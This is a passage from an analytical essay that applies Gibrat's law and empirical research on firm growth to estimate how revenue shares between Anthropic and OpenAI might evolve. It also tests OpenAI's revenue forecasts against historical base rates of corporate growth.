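log ratio = ln(A's starting revenue / B's starting revenue) + (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (a_T − b_T)

A boom can therefore change the split between the two firms only indirectly, if young and fast-growing markets also have larger shocks.

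If A's revenue is $81 billion and B's is $70 billion, A has 54% of the pair's revenue, and the log ratio is ln(81/70), or 0.146. The first figure is roughly Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026. The second is roughly OpenAI's in early autumn, which Mills reports using Anthropic's accounting method.

Suppose each firm's yearly shock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and independent of the other firm's. Then in about two years out of three, a firm's revenue ends between 61% and 165% of its typical value for that year. The variance of a − b is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 a year, so after T years the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(0.5T).

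A firm with 80% of the pair's revenue is four times as large as its rival, which is a log ratio of ln 4, or 1.386. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

P(B leads after T years) = Φ(−0.146 / √(0.5T))

P(A has at least 80%) = Φ((0.146 − 1.386) / √(0.5T))

P(B has at least 80%) = Φ((−0.146 − 1.386) / √(0.5T))

After three years, √(0.5T) is 1.22, and the probability that B leads is Φ(−0.119), or about 45%. The probability of having at least an 80% share is 15.6% for A and 10.5% for B, so the probability that one of them does is about 26%.

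| Years | B leads | A has at least 80% | B has at least 80% | Either has at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 16% | 11% | 26% |
| 5 | 46% | 22% | 17% | 38% |
| 10 | 47% | 29% | 25% | 54% |
| 20 | 48% | 35% | 31% | 66% |

(Rounding explains the sums that are one point out.)

Concentration becomes likely within a decade, but A's present lead barely helps predict which firm will dominate. If one firm holds 80% after ten years, there is only a 54% chance that it is A. A larger lead helps more, though A would still be far from certain to lead. If B's revenue is 50, which is OpenAI's run rate on its own accounting method, B's chance of leading falls to 35% after three years and 41% after ten.

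Dominance reached this way is not especially durable either. A firm with exactly 80% of the pair's revenue has a 27% chance of being the smaller one ten years later. The chance that its rival overtakes it at some point in that decade is about twice as high, because some overtaken firms regain the lead. So the law gives some support to the claim that the market will become concentrated, but much less to the claim that the same firm will stay in the lead.

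The assumption that the firms do not affect one another is hard to defend for Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers, so a good year for one may be a bad year for the other. If their shocks have a correlation of −0.5, the probability that one firm has at least an 80% share after three years rises from 26% to 36%. If the correlation is +0.5, as it might be when changes in chip supply or demand affect both firms alike, the probability falls to 11%. B's chance of leading stays between 43% and 46%.

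### What could limit the spread

Kalecki thought the law's ever-growing variance unrealistic. If the variance kept growing, one firm would eventually hold almost all of every old industry. He accepted that Gibrat's argument was formally correct, so he changed an assumption and let large firms grow proportionally less on average than small ones. Shocks still spread firm sizes apart, but the slower growth of large firms offsets this, so the distribution stays lognormal with a constant variance.

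A mild pull of this kind greatly changes the long-run result for two firms. Suppose that a tenth of the log ratio disappears each year before the new shocks arrive. The variance of the log ratio then levels off at about 2.6, where the yearly pull cancels the 0.5 that the shocks add. The probability that one firm has at least an 80% share settles at about 39%, whereas under Gibrat's law it would keep rising towards 100%.

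The American economist Herbert Simon proposed a different brake in 1955. In his process, as Steindl describes it, growth arrives in units, such as new customers. Each unit goes to a new firm with a fixed probability, and otherwise to an existing firm with a probability proportional to its size. Existing firms can keep growing indefinitely, but a stream of small entrants offsets their growth.

Growth that lifts both leading firms equally doesn't change the ratio between them, but market growth lowers their combined share if new firms capture some of it. Under Simon's rule, if newcomers capture a tenth of all new demand, a tenfold increase in the market multiplies the established firms' combined share by about 0.79 on average. Two firms that start with 89% of revenue, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the narrow count of AI start-ups, would fall to about 71%.

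Under Simon's rule with no new entrants, the two firms' shares soon settle down, even though both firms have the same expected percentage growth, as in Gibrat's law. If A and B start with 81 and 70 contracts worth $1 billion each, and each new contract goes to one of them with probability proportional to its size, A's long-run share lies between about 46% and 62% in 95% of cases, and neither firm comes near 80%. Each contract is small compared with the firm, so good and bad luck average out.

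This rule satisfies what the glossary of *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* calls Gibrat's law for means, which requires only that average growth not depend on size. It breaks the full law, which also requires volatility to be the same at every size. According to *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates* (Riccaboni, Pammolli and colleagues, 2009), the volatility of real firms falls as they grow, but more slowly than Simon's model implies.

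The spread of the two AI developers' shares therefore depends on whether shocks hit a whole firm at once or one customer at a time. A new model reaches nearly all of a developer's customers within days, and Mowshowitz blamed a run of unpopular releases for Anthropic's slower third quarter. Anthropic's five largest customers also provide about a quarter of its revenue. Both facts suggest firm-wide shocks, and so the wider spread of shares that Gibrat's law implies.

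### How far the ratio has really moved

The yearly shock of 0.5 is an assumption that can be roughly checked against the two companies' revenue history. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave run rates of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). The table treats these as year-end figures. The mid-2025 figures for both companies come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), and the May 2026 figures come from Tech Brew's *The underdog era*, which cites an estimate of $30 billion to $33 billion for OpenAI. The rest are the run rates already given. Amounts are in billions of dollars, gross for Anthropic and net for OpenAI.

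| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Log ratio | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0.10 | 2 | −3.00 | – |
| End of 2024 | 0.88 | 6 | −1.92 | +0.09 |
| About end of July 2025 | 5 | 13 | −0.96 | +0.14 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | 20 | −0.80 | +0.03 |
| End of May 2026 | 47 | 31.5 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| End of July 2026 | 65 | 40 | +0.49 | +0.04 |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | 50 | +0.35 | −0.07 |

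The log ratio rose by similar amounts in each period, by 1.08 in 2024, by 1.12 in 2025 and by 1.15 in the first nine months of 2026. A rise of 1.1 means Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled relative to OpenAI's. This agrees with the trends Epoch AI fitted in February 2026.

The movement was much less even within each year. The ratio hardly changed in the last five months of 2025, then rose by 1.2 in the next five. Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, and Anthropic's at $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion. The log ratio of quarterly revenue therefore rose by 0.73, about twice the standard deviation that the example implies for three months. Anthropic's sales first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

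Between the end of 2023 and September 2026, the log ratio rose by 3.35. With yearly shocks of 0.5 and no difference in expected growth, the change over that period would have a standard deviation of 1.17, and the chance of a change this large in either direction would be about 0.4%. At least one of the example's assumptions therefore fits the past badly. The shocks may have been larger than 0.5, or Anthropic may have had a higher expected growth rate than OpenAI.

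The data cannot show whether Anthropic's gains came from luck or from a constant advantage in expected growth. If expected growth was equal, the three yearly steps imply shocks of about 0.83 per firm. If Anthropic had a constant advantage, the same steps imply shocks of only about 0.16, because they barely vary around their average. If that advantage continued at its past average for three more years, Anthropic would have about 98% of the pair's revenue. If the gains were luck, they don't help predict the next three years. Since July, the ratio of the two firms' revenues has moved the other way.

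Larger shocks make high concentration much more likely but have little effect on which firm leads. If expected growth is equal and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.25, the probability that one firm has at least 80% is 3% after three years and 22% after ten. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the probabilities are 48% and 70%. B's chance of leading after three years is 41% with the smaller shocks and 47% with the larger ones.

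### Why two firms cannot test the law

Three yearly steps are too few to measure volatility. Even if Anthropic's advantage was constant, a standard 95% interval for the size of the yearly shock runs from about 0.08 to 1.0, which includes almost any plausible value.

Errors in the data make this worse. Overstating one company's run rate by 30% shifts the log ratio by 0.26. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in December 2023 is $1.6 billion instead of $2 billion, and using it would cut the 2024 step from 1.08 to 0.85.

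The choice of firms also biases the result. People compare Anthropic with OpenAI because Anthropic caught up. They don't track the same log ratio for the many AI start-ups that had $100 million of revenue or less in 2023 and stayed small. Among many firms with equal prospects, a few will have several very good years in a row, and those firms attract attention afterwards. Measuring such a firm's growth from when it was small will make it seem to grow systematically faster, even if it was only lucky.

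Gibrat's law says that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, and two firms are too few to test this. Both companies grew larger every year while their products, customers and competitors also changed. If their growth slows now, the cause could be their size, the age of the market or a weak product, and there is no small firm in the same position to compare them with.

A few more years of data would not help much in telling whether the two firms' expected growth differs. Suppose Anthropic's expected log growth is 0.2 a year higher than OpenAI's, so that its revenue typically grows 22% a year relative to OpenAI's. If the two started equal, Anthropic would typically be more than seven times as large after ten years, which is a decisive commercial advantage. But if each firm's growth is subject to independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about fifty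 years of data before the average yearly change in the log ratio of their revenues was two standard errors from zero, the usual minimum for telling a real difference from noise.

Economists get around this by observing thousands of firms over the same few years. Fujiwara and colleagues used lists of all the large firms in several European countries between 1992 and 2001, including nearly 16,000 French firms with sales of at least €15 million. They sorted the firms into size classes spanning a hundredfold range and found almost the same distribution of growth rates in every class, as Gibrat's law requires. But their data cover only firms that survived, and they conjecture that the law fails for smaller firms.

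## How do real firms depart from Gibrat's law?

The large European firms that Fujiwara and colleagues studied fit Gibrat's law well, but a wider range of firms departs from it. Years of extreme growth or decline are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Large firms' growth varies less than small firms', young firms that survive outgrow old ones, and most firms that grow very fast don't do so again. Some of these departures help a market leader stay ahead, while others make that harder.

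### Extreme years are common

Under Gibrat's assumptions, log growth over a long enough period follows a bell curve. But Stanley, Amaral and colleagues found in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (1996) that the distribution of yearly log growth among companies with similar sales has an exponential form.

Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Scaling behavior in economics*, gave more detail for all publicly traded US manufacturers from 1974 to 1993. They grouped firms into classes by sales, each spanning an eightfold range, and plotted how often each growth rate occurred. On a logarithmic vertical axis the plot looks like a tent, with two nearly straight sides that meet at the average growth rate. The formula for this shape, the *Laplace distribution*, is

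p(g) = (1 / 2a) × exp(−|g − m| / a)

where g is log growth, m is its average and a sets the width. A Laplace curve has more years of almost no change than a normal curve of the same spread, and also more years of extreme change.

Pooling very different industries could by itself produce a tent-shaped distribution, so Bottazzi and Secchi, in *Explaining the Distribution of Firms Growth Rates*, looked at industries one at a time. They used the sales of 8,091 Italian manufacturers in 55 industries between 1989 and 1996, and treated firms that merged as one firm for the whole period so that acquisitions would not count as growth. They fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter b, which is 1 for a Laplace curve and 2 for a normal one. For all the industries together, b was 0.965. Only four of the 55 industries had a value significantly outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1.

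Fu, Pammolli and colleagues, in *The Growth of Business Firms*, studied the growth of 7,184 drug companies and their 189,303 products, of all listed US firms from 1973 to 2004, and of the national output of 195 countries. In all of these the centre of the distribution is close to Laplace, but the far tails are fatter. The frequency of very large changes falls as the inverse cube of log growth. The chance of exceeding a given log change therefore falls as the inverse square of that change, so doubling the threshold cuts the chance to about a quarter.

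Many of the same researchers published a formula that covers both the centre and the tails, as Pammolli, Fu and colleagues, in *A Generalized Preferential Attachment Model for Business Firms Growth Rates*:

p(g) = 2V / [√(g² + 2V) × (|g| + √(g² + 2V))²]

V sets the width of the distribution. The probability of a change larger than |g| in either direction, found by integrating the density, is 1 / (x + √(1 + x²))², where x = |g| / √(2V).

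The table compares the three curves after setting them to the same typical change, meaning the change that half of all years exceed.

| Change in log sales, up or down | Normal | Laplace | Pammolli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 times the typical change | 4.3% | 12.5% | 15.8% |
| Over 5 times | 0.07% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Over 10 times | 1 in 65 billion | 0.1% | 1.9% |

For a firm whose log sales typically change by 0.1 a year, or about 10%, the last row represents a year in which sales grow or shrink by a factor of 2.7. Such a year would practically never happen under a normal curve, but under the fitted formula about one firm in fifty has one in any given year.

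Real data contain even larger jumps. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) uses more than a million growth rates from 24,233 listed US firms between 1961 and 2020, comparing each quarter's sales with those of the same quarter a year earlier. In about one case in a thousand, sales had risen or fallen by a factor of more than 150. Most of these firms probably had almost no sales in one of the two quarters.

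Part of the excess comes from mixing stable firms with volatile ones. When Moran and colleagues divided each firm's growth by its usual volatility, about 90% of the observations fitted a normal curve. The tails were still too fat, and they were no thinner among the largest firms, so a large firm can also have a year far outside its past experience.

Fat tails make a rival much more likely to overtake the leader suddenly when firms' growth usually varies little. Suppose a leader has 80% of the combined revenue of itself and one rival, and each firm's yearly growth shock has a standard deviation of 0.25. The chance that the rival overtakes within a year is about 1 in 23,000 with normal shocks and about 1 in 1,000 with Laplace shocks. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the chance is 2.5% with normal shocks and 2.9% with Laplace shocks, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters.

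The shape also matters less over longer periods. For growth over seven years, Bottazzi and Secchi found that b rose to 1.24, part of the way to a normal curve. Assuming normal shocks therefore distorts odds for a decade ahead less than odds for next year.

One explanation for the tent-shaped distribution of growth rates is that growth comes in bunches. In Bottazzi and Secchi's model, all firms start alike, and luck determines which ones win more business opportunities. A firm's chance of winning the next opportunity rises with the number it has already won in the same period. *Firms as Bundles of Discrete Resources* (Coad, 2011) reaches a similar result from the way a firm's resources depend on one another, so that adding one leads the firm to add others. For example, a developer that rents a large data centre has a reason to hire more sales staff to sell its capacity, and then more engineers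 to serve the new customers.

### Large firms are steadier

Gibrat's law in its full form requires growth to be equally volatile at every size. In practice volatility falls as firms get larger, roughly according to

σ(S) = constant × S^(−β)

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly log growth and S is the firm's sales. Amaral and colleagues estimated β at 0.20, with an error of 0.03 either way, for firms with sales from under $1,000 to over $100 billion. The model of Riccaboni and colleagues gives values from 0.14 to 0.2 for realistic numbers of products. Metzig and Gordon (2013), in *A Model for Scaling in Firms' Size and Growth Rate Distribution*, list estimates for firms from several studies that run from 0.15 to 0.3.

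If β is 0.2, a firm 100 times as large as another is 40% as volatile, since 100^(−0.2) ≈ 0.40. If β is 0.14, it is 52% as volatile.

Moran and colleagues sorted their firms by size into 25 groups of about 970 each. Average volatility was 1.22 in the group of smallest firms and 0.22 in the group of largest firms. The average for all firms was 0.48, so the standard deviation of 0.5 in the earlier two-firm example is close to that of an average listed company, and the largest companies are less than half as volatile.

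With the lower figure, a large lead takes longer to develop and is less likely to be reversed. In the example of two firms with $81 billion and $70 billion of revenue and equal expected growth, lowering the standard deviation of yearly growth shocks from 0.5 to 0.22 cuts the probability that either firm has at least 80% of their combined revenue after ten years from 54% to 16%. It also cuts the probability that a firm starting with 80% is the smaller one ten years later from 27% to 8%.

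#### Firms as collections of products

The usual explanation is that a large firm sells many products, and a bad year for one cancels out a good year for another. If a firm's products all have the same volatility σ₀ and fluctuate independently, its own volatility is

σ = σ₀ × √H

where H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the products' shares of the firm's sales, on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm with one product has an H of 1 and gets no protection. With 100 equal products, H is 0.01 and the firm is a tenth as volatile as each product.

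Having more products reduces real firms' volatility less than this. In the drug company data, Fu and colleagues found that volatility is proportional to the number of products raised to the power −0.28, so a firm with 100 products has about 28% of the volatility of a firm with one. They attribute the weaker effect to most firms getting the bulk of their sales from a few blockbusters.

According to Riccaboni and colleagues, economists already disagreed about the cause of this gap in the 1960s. Simon and Mansfield thought that the parts of a firm move together because they share the same managers. Hymer and Pashigian thought that large firms take more risk because of economies of scale and monopoly power.

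Riccaboni and colleagues expect a large firm to be about as volatile as a small one if its effective number of products is below 2. They calculate this number by dividing the firm's total sales by those of its largest product. Anthropic's effective number is only 1.3 if its usage fees, which make up 79% of its revenue, count as one product.

Splitting usage fees into coding, customer service and other uses would raise the number, but those uses all depend on the same few models. If a firm has K equal products, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the formula becomes

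σ = σ₀ × √(1/K + ρ × (1 − 1/K))

A firm with 100 products that have a correlation of 0.5 still has 71% of the volatility of a single product. Adding more products would hardly lower this.

Suppose we count customers instead, and each of Anthropic's five largest provides 5% of its revenue while all the others are tiny. H is then 0.0125, and if customers' spending changed independently, the company's revenue would be only 11% as volatile as a single customer's spending. A developer is therefore well protected against losing one customer, but not against releasing a weak model, because all its customers would notice at about the same time.

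Anthropic's revenue growth has been less steady than its size would suggest. Its quarterly log revenue growth had a standard deviation of about 0.28 over the four quarters to September 2026. If the quarters were independent, yearly volatility would be about 0.56, slightly above the average for listed US firms and two and a half times that of the largest. Four quarters are too few to give a reliable figure.

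#### Doubts about the product account

Moran and colleagues tested the product account more closely and rejected it as a full explanation. If it were right, some large firms would depend on one or two products and be about as volatile as small firms, so the distribution of large firms' volatilities would have a second peak at the high end. The researchers found no such peak, and very volatile large firms were much rarer than the models predicted.

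The largest firms in the study were nevertheless more volatile than the power law predicts. The researchers suggest that the parts of a firm move together more as it grows, because they share suppliers, customers and a reputation. In support of this, they found that large firms' growth is more closely tied to the growth of the whole economy and of other firms of similar size. The AI developers also share suppliers with each other, so a chip shortage would probably slow both at once and have little effect on the ratio between their sizes.

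### Size, age and average growth

If large firms grew more slowly on average than small ones, any lead would tend to shrink. The evidence is mixed. Amaral and colleagues report that Evans and Hall, who measured size by number of employees, each found that average growth declines slightly with size, while Singh and Whittington, who measured size by assets, found that it rises slightly.

In their own data, they found no significant relationship between firm size and growth. The best-fitting slope was below 0.01 in absolute value, and it was positive in some years and negative in others. A slope of −0.01 means that a firm 100 times as large as another grows about 4.5% less per year. At that slope, the log of the size ratio between two firms would shrink by about 1% a year and take around 70 years to halve, which is too slow to threaten a leader on any timescale that matters for AI.

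#### The effect of failures

Many of the studies that find slower growth among large firms count only firms that survived. Small firms fail more often, so leaving out the failures raises their measured average growth more than that of large firms.

| | Starting firms | Failures | Growth of survivors | Change in the group's total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 100 | 20 | +25% | 0% |
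| Large firms | 100 | 2 | +2% | about 0% |

Both groups have the same total sales as before, but someone studying only the survivors would conclude that small firms grow much faster. Amaral and colleagues cite work by Dunne and others that accounted for failures. Average growth still fell with size among single-site firms. Among multi-site firms it rose modestly with size, because larger firms' lower failure rate outweighed the slower growth of those that survived.

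The growth of surviving firms shows a market leader how fast a challenger will grow if it stays in business. The challengers' combined market share depends on the growth of all firms, including those that fail, and by that measure small firms grow little or no faster than large ones.

#### The effect of age

Small firms are often young, and a firm's age matters more to its growth than its size does. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013), in *Who Creates Jobs?*, used US Census Bureau records to compare job growth across firms and found no systematic relationship between size and growth after controlling for age. NBER's *Who Creates Jobs?* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the younger companies are, the more jobs they create, whatever their size. It describes start-ups as "up or out" because many fail while the survivors grow quickly.

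OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so both are young for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Their youth could explain part of their fast growth, and on this evidence that growth should slow as they age, even if nothing goes wrong. Because both are ageing, this has little effect on the ratio between their revenues. If anything, Anthropic would benefit from its youth for a few years longer.

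The age effect helps later start-ups much more, at least those that survive. All of this evidence on job growth is a poor guide to AI developers' sales growth, because a developer can multiply its revenue by selling more computing time without hiring in proportion.

#### Why firms do not spread apart forever

Under Gibrat's law the spread of firm sizes should widen every year, but Amaral and colleagues found that the distribution of sales among US manufacturers barely changed between 1974 and 1993. The same data show no sign that large firms grow more slowly, which was Kalecki's explanation for a stable spread.

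The more likely cause is firm turnover. Every year new companies entered the data and others left through mergers, name changes or bankruptcy, and a firm's chance of leaving was nearly the same at every size. Some new companies were large from the start because they had split off from very large ones, as when the telephone company AT&T separated from its equipment maker Lucent and its computer business NCR. A leader can therefore lose market share through a break-up or the arrival of a large new rival, even if its own growth never slows.

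### Growth spurts seldom repeat

Gibrat assumed that a firm's growth in one period is independent of its growth in the next. Among fast-growing firms, the two are often negatively related. *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?* (Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2015) uses 432,689 observations of Swedish firms from 1998 to 2008. High-growth firms had declining growth rates in the three years before their rapid growth, and very few of them repeated it.

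Another Swedish study, Tillväxtanalys' *The dynamics of high-growth firms*, used the number of employees in all private firms between 1999 and 2008. It found that a firm's growth over three years was generally negatively correlated with its growth over the previous three, so firms that had grown fast tended to grow more slowly afterwards, and vice versa.

Most firms in a national register are tiny, which explains some of the departure from Gibrat's law. A firm that goes from two employees to four has doubled. To keep up that pace, it must hire four more people, then eight, but it may have hired the two new employees only because of one large order.

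Firms' finances also limit their growth. Daunfeldt, Halvarsson and Mihaescu (2016), in *High-Growth Firms*, found that Swedish high-growth firms started out with low profits and weak finances, which they think might explain why so few keep growing quickly. Bottazzi, Secchi and Tamagni, in *Financial Constraints and Firm Dynamics*, used official credit ratings to identify firms that had trouble raising money. These firms grew less, their good years tended to be followed by bad ones and vice versa, and those that could have grown quickly missed attractive opportunities.

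Anthropic has an operating loss and large computing contracts, and it depends heavily on outside funding, as does OpenAI. Investors have so far provided this funding readily, so it does not currently limit either company's growth. If investors became more cautious, a lack of funding would quickly limit both companies. It would limit Alphabet much less, because Alphabet can pay for AI from its other businesses.

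#### Evidence of momentum

Large companies may behave differently from the average Swedish firm. Moran and colleagues simulated growth over two, three and four years by adding up simulated yearly growth rates as if the years were independent. Extreme outcomes were more common in the real data than in the simulation. The researchers infer that firms go through good, bad or unusually volatile periods that last several years.

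Older studies conflict on whether a firm's growth in one year is correlated with its growth in the next. According to Amaral and colleagues, Singh and Whittington found a positive correlation, while Hall found none. In Bottazzi and Secchi's Italian data, the correlation varies by industry.

Even a mild correlation between one year's growth and the next changes the odds of concentration. In the example with shocks of 0.5, a correlation of −0.2 lowers the probability that one firm has at least 80% after ten years from 54% to 46%, because gains partly reverse. A correlation of +0.2 raises it to 61%.

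The AI developers' history is too short to show which of these cases applies to them. The Swedish studies measure whether firms that grew fast for three years did so again in the next three. By October 2026, Anthropic had completed only one three-year period since its run rate reached $100 million.

OpenAI is slightly further along. Its run rate rose about a hundredfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 4.6-fold a year, and then grew at a pace of 3.4-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026. Growth has slowed, as the Swedish results would suggest, but the spurt is far from over.

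### Lasting differences between firms

*Type dependence* means that some firms have a higher expected growth rate than others for many years, whatever their size. It differs from momentum, which fades after a few years. *Framing the empirical findings on firm growth* explains that if Gibrat's law holds, no firm can persistently outperform or underperform the others, so the law rules out type dependence.

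This departure would do the most to make dominance last. Suppose the firm with $81 billion has expected log growth 0.2 a year higher than the firm with $70 billion. The table shows the larger firm's position after ten years with the volatility of an average listed firm and with that of the largest firms.

| | Yearly shocks of 0.5 | Yearly shocks of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Still leads, equal expected growth | 53% | 56% |
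| Still leads, advantage of 0.2 | 83% | 99% |
| Has at least 80%, equal expected growth | 29% | 10% |
| Has at least 80%, advantage of 0.2 | 63% | 78% |

Low volatility keeps the two firms close together if their prospects are equal. If one has a lasting advantage, low volatility makes its dominance more certain, because luck rarely interrupts it. The advantage is also easier to detect, since telling it from noise would take about ten years of data instead of about fifty.

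The Swedish results suggest that lasting advantages are uncommon. If many firms had them, fast growth in one three-year period would usually predict fast growth in the next. But if one firm in a thousand had a lasting advantage, the correlation across hundreds of thousands of firms would hardly change, and those firms could still become the largest in their industries.

We would expect the "up or out" pattern among start-ups if young firms differ in quality and competition gradually reveals which ones are good. Luck could produce the same pattern, since a new firm has little money to survive a bad year. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the survivors long enough to see whether the firms that grew fastest early on continue to do so.

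Anthropic's steady gains on OpenAI may have ended in July 2026, after three years. If so, they are better described as momentum, though they looked like a lasting difference between the firms until then.

### Which departures protect a leader

Of the departures from Gibrat's law, the steadier growth of large firms protects an established lead most, provided the leader's own growth really is steady. The effect is clearest in Metzig and Gordon's model, where equally profitable firms compete at random for a fixed number of workers. On average every firm keeps its size, but a small firm may by chance attract no workers in some period and disappear, which almost never happens to a large firm. Without new entrants, the number of firms would keep shrinking until one employed everybody, so the model replaces each firm that disappears with a new one.

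A lasting advantage in expected growth would also protect a leader, if the leader is the firm that has it, while momentum helps a leader for a few years at most.

The other departures favour the rest of the market. Fast growth usually slows with age and rarely repeats, and because growth shocks are fat-tailed, a firm can lose in a year a lead that took several years to build. Average growth depends too weakly on size to matter either way. Fujiwara and colleagues found that among large European firms, a move from one size to another was as common as the reverse. For every firm that grew from €100 million to €200 million in a year, for example, about one shrank from €200 million to €100 million.

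Small firms' greater volatility also makes them much more likely to overtake larger firms than they would be if all firms were equally volatile. For example, a challenger might be 100 times smaller than a leader with a volatility of 0.22 and have the same expected growth. If the challenger's volatility were also 0.22, its chance of being the larger firm after ten years would be about one in 700,000. With a β of 0.2, its volatility is 0.55 and its chance is about 0.7%. The 0.7% estimate is somewhat too high, because the challenger would become less volatile as it grew.

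With twenty such challengers, the chance that at least one overtakes the leader within the decade would be up to 13%. Each one alone is unlikely to do so, and nobody could say in advance which would succeed. The calculation covers only small firms that start far behind. Alphabet has the resources of a very large company and an AI business of unknown size, so its chance of overtaking the leader could be much higher.

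## What became of earlier firms that grew this fast?

The Swedish data on growth spurts mostly cover tiny firms, so they are a weak guide to companies multiplying revenues in the billions of dollars. Firms that were already large when they grew quickly are a closer comparison, but there are few of them, and their growth ended in very different ways.

### Base rates since 1950

In autumn 2025 OpenAI forecast revenue of $145 billion for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. That would be a 39-fold increase in five years, or 108% a year. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), two analysts at Morgan Stanley's investment arm, compared this growth with a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Their *reference class*, the set of cases they chose for the comparison, was every five-year period between 1950 and 2024 in which a US public company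 started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars.

Across 18,897 such periods, sales grew 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company reached 108%.

Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 OpenAI also expected about $200 billion of revenue in 2030. Reaching that from about $13 billion in 2025 requires growth of 73% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan tested this forecast too, along with one from the software company Oracle, which expected its cloud business to grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years.

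| Starting sales (2024 dollars) | Five-year periods | Average yearly growth | Standard deviation | Forecast tested | Periods that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 7.0% | 10.6 points | OpenAI 2024–2029, 108% | 0 |
| $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 5.7% | 9.6 points | Oracle's cloud 2025–2030, 75% | 0 |
| $10–15 billion | almost 3,700 | – | – | OpenAI 2025–2030, 73% | 0 |
| $6.5 billion or more | over 16,400 | – | – | OpenAI 2025–2030, 73% | 0 |

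OpenAI then raised its forecasts to $184 billion for 2029 and $284 billion for 2030. In a May follow-up, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) calculated that these forecasts imply growth of 118% a year from 2024 to 2029 and 85% a year from 2025 to 2030, and they again found no precedent.

They also adjusted the figures for inflation after readers asked for it. In real terms, and with the sample extended to 2025, average growth for firms with $2 billion to $5 billion of sales falls from 6.9% to 3.7% a year, and the standard deviation barely changes. If inflation is 3% a year, the growth in OpenAI's original forecast falls from 108% to about 102% a year, so the adjustment makes no practical difference.

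The fastest-growing firm in the sample was America Online (AOL), an internet provider, whose sales grew 103% a year from 1997 to 2001. In 2001 it merged with the media company Time Warner, which had more than five times its sales, so the merger alone increased AOL's sales more than sixfold. Without it, AOL would have grown by roughly 42% a year at most. In most of the 25 fastest growth periods, sales also grew mainly through mergers and acquisitions. About a third of the 25 were in this century, and the firms involved, including Alphabet, Tesla and the payments company Block, relied more on their own sales growth. The record for growth without mergers or acquisitions is therefore well below 103% a year, which makes OpenAI's forecast more unusual than the comparison with AOL suggests.

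### How unlikely is an outcome with no precedent?

A growth rate of 108% is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average of 7.0%. If growth rates were normally distributed, a rate that high would occur about once in 10²¹ periods.

Mauboussin and Callahan call this a normal approximation and explain in an endnote that sales growth does not follow a normal curve. Companies grew 55% to 60% a year in about 19 of the 18,897 five-year periods, or about 0.1%, while a normal curve would predict 0.05 periods. In the updated sample of 19,264 periods, AOL's growth was 8.7 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal curve, growth that high would occur about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ periods.

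Firm growth has fat tails, which explains the difference. Under a Laplace curve with the same average and standard deviation, the chance of 108% growth is about 1 in 1.4 million, a million billion times higher than under a normal curve. Even the Laplace curve predicts fewer than half the number of periods with 55% to 60% growth that actually occurred, so the standard-deviation figure can't be used as a probability.

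A different approach uses only the count of past cases. Suppose that before seeing any data we consider every probability p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After N independent cases without a success, the estimate of p is

∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Mauboussin and Callahan mention this rule and another, 3/N, which gives roughly the highest probability that is still consistent with the data at 95% confidence. It comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05.

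Both rules assume independent cases, but the periods overlap. A firm whose sales stay between $2 billion and $5 billion for nine years contributes nine starting years, and periods that begin in consecutive years share four of their five years. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, an average of about 8.5 each.

| What counts as one case | N | 1/(N + 2) | 3/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-year period | 18,897 | 0.005% (1 in 18,899) | 0.016% |
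| A company | 2,229 | 0.045% (1 in 2,231) | 0.13% |

Counting companies instead of periods makes the estimate eight times higher. Mauboussin and Callahan report that both rules give less than a tenth of one percent. That is true when N is the number of periods, but 3/N gives a higher figure when N is the number of companies. The right number of independent cases probably lies between the number of companies and the number of periods, since a company observed for thirty years provides more than one piece of evidence.

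These estimates mostly reflect the size of the sample. If it had twice as many companies and still no successes, the estimates would halve, though nothing about OpenAI would have changed. The rules also treat OpenAI as a random draw from the reference class, which is their weakest assumption.

### Which firms are comparable?

Some readers suggested comparing OpenAI only with technology companies. Mauboussin and Callahan replied that this reflects the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a narrow scenario more likely than a broader one that contains it. The full sample already includes every technology company, so limiting the comparison to them cannot add a firm that grew faster.

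This settles what the record is, but not how likely fast growth is. The share of software firms that grow quickly can easily be higher than the share of all firms that do, just as the share of basketball players over two metres tall is higher than the share of all people. Their own figures point this way:

| Firms with $2–5 billion of sales | Periods | Average yearly growth | Standard deviation |
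|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1 points |
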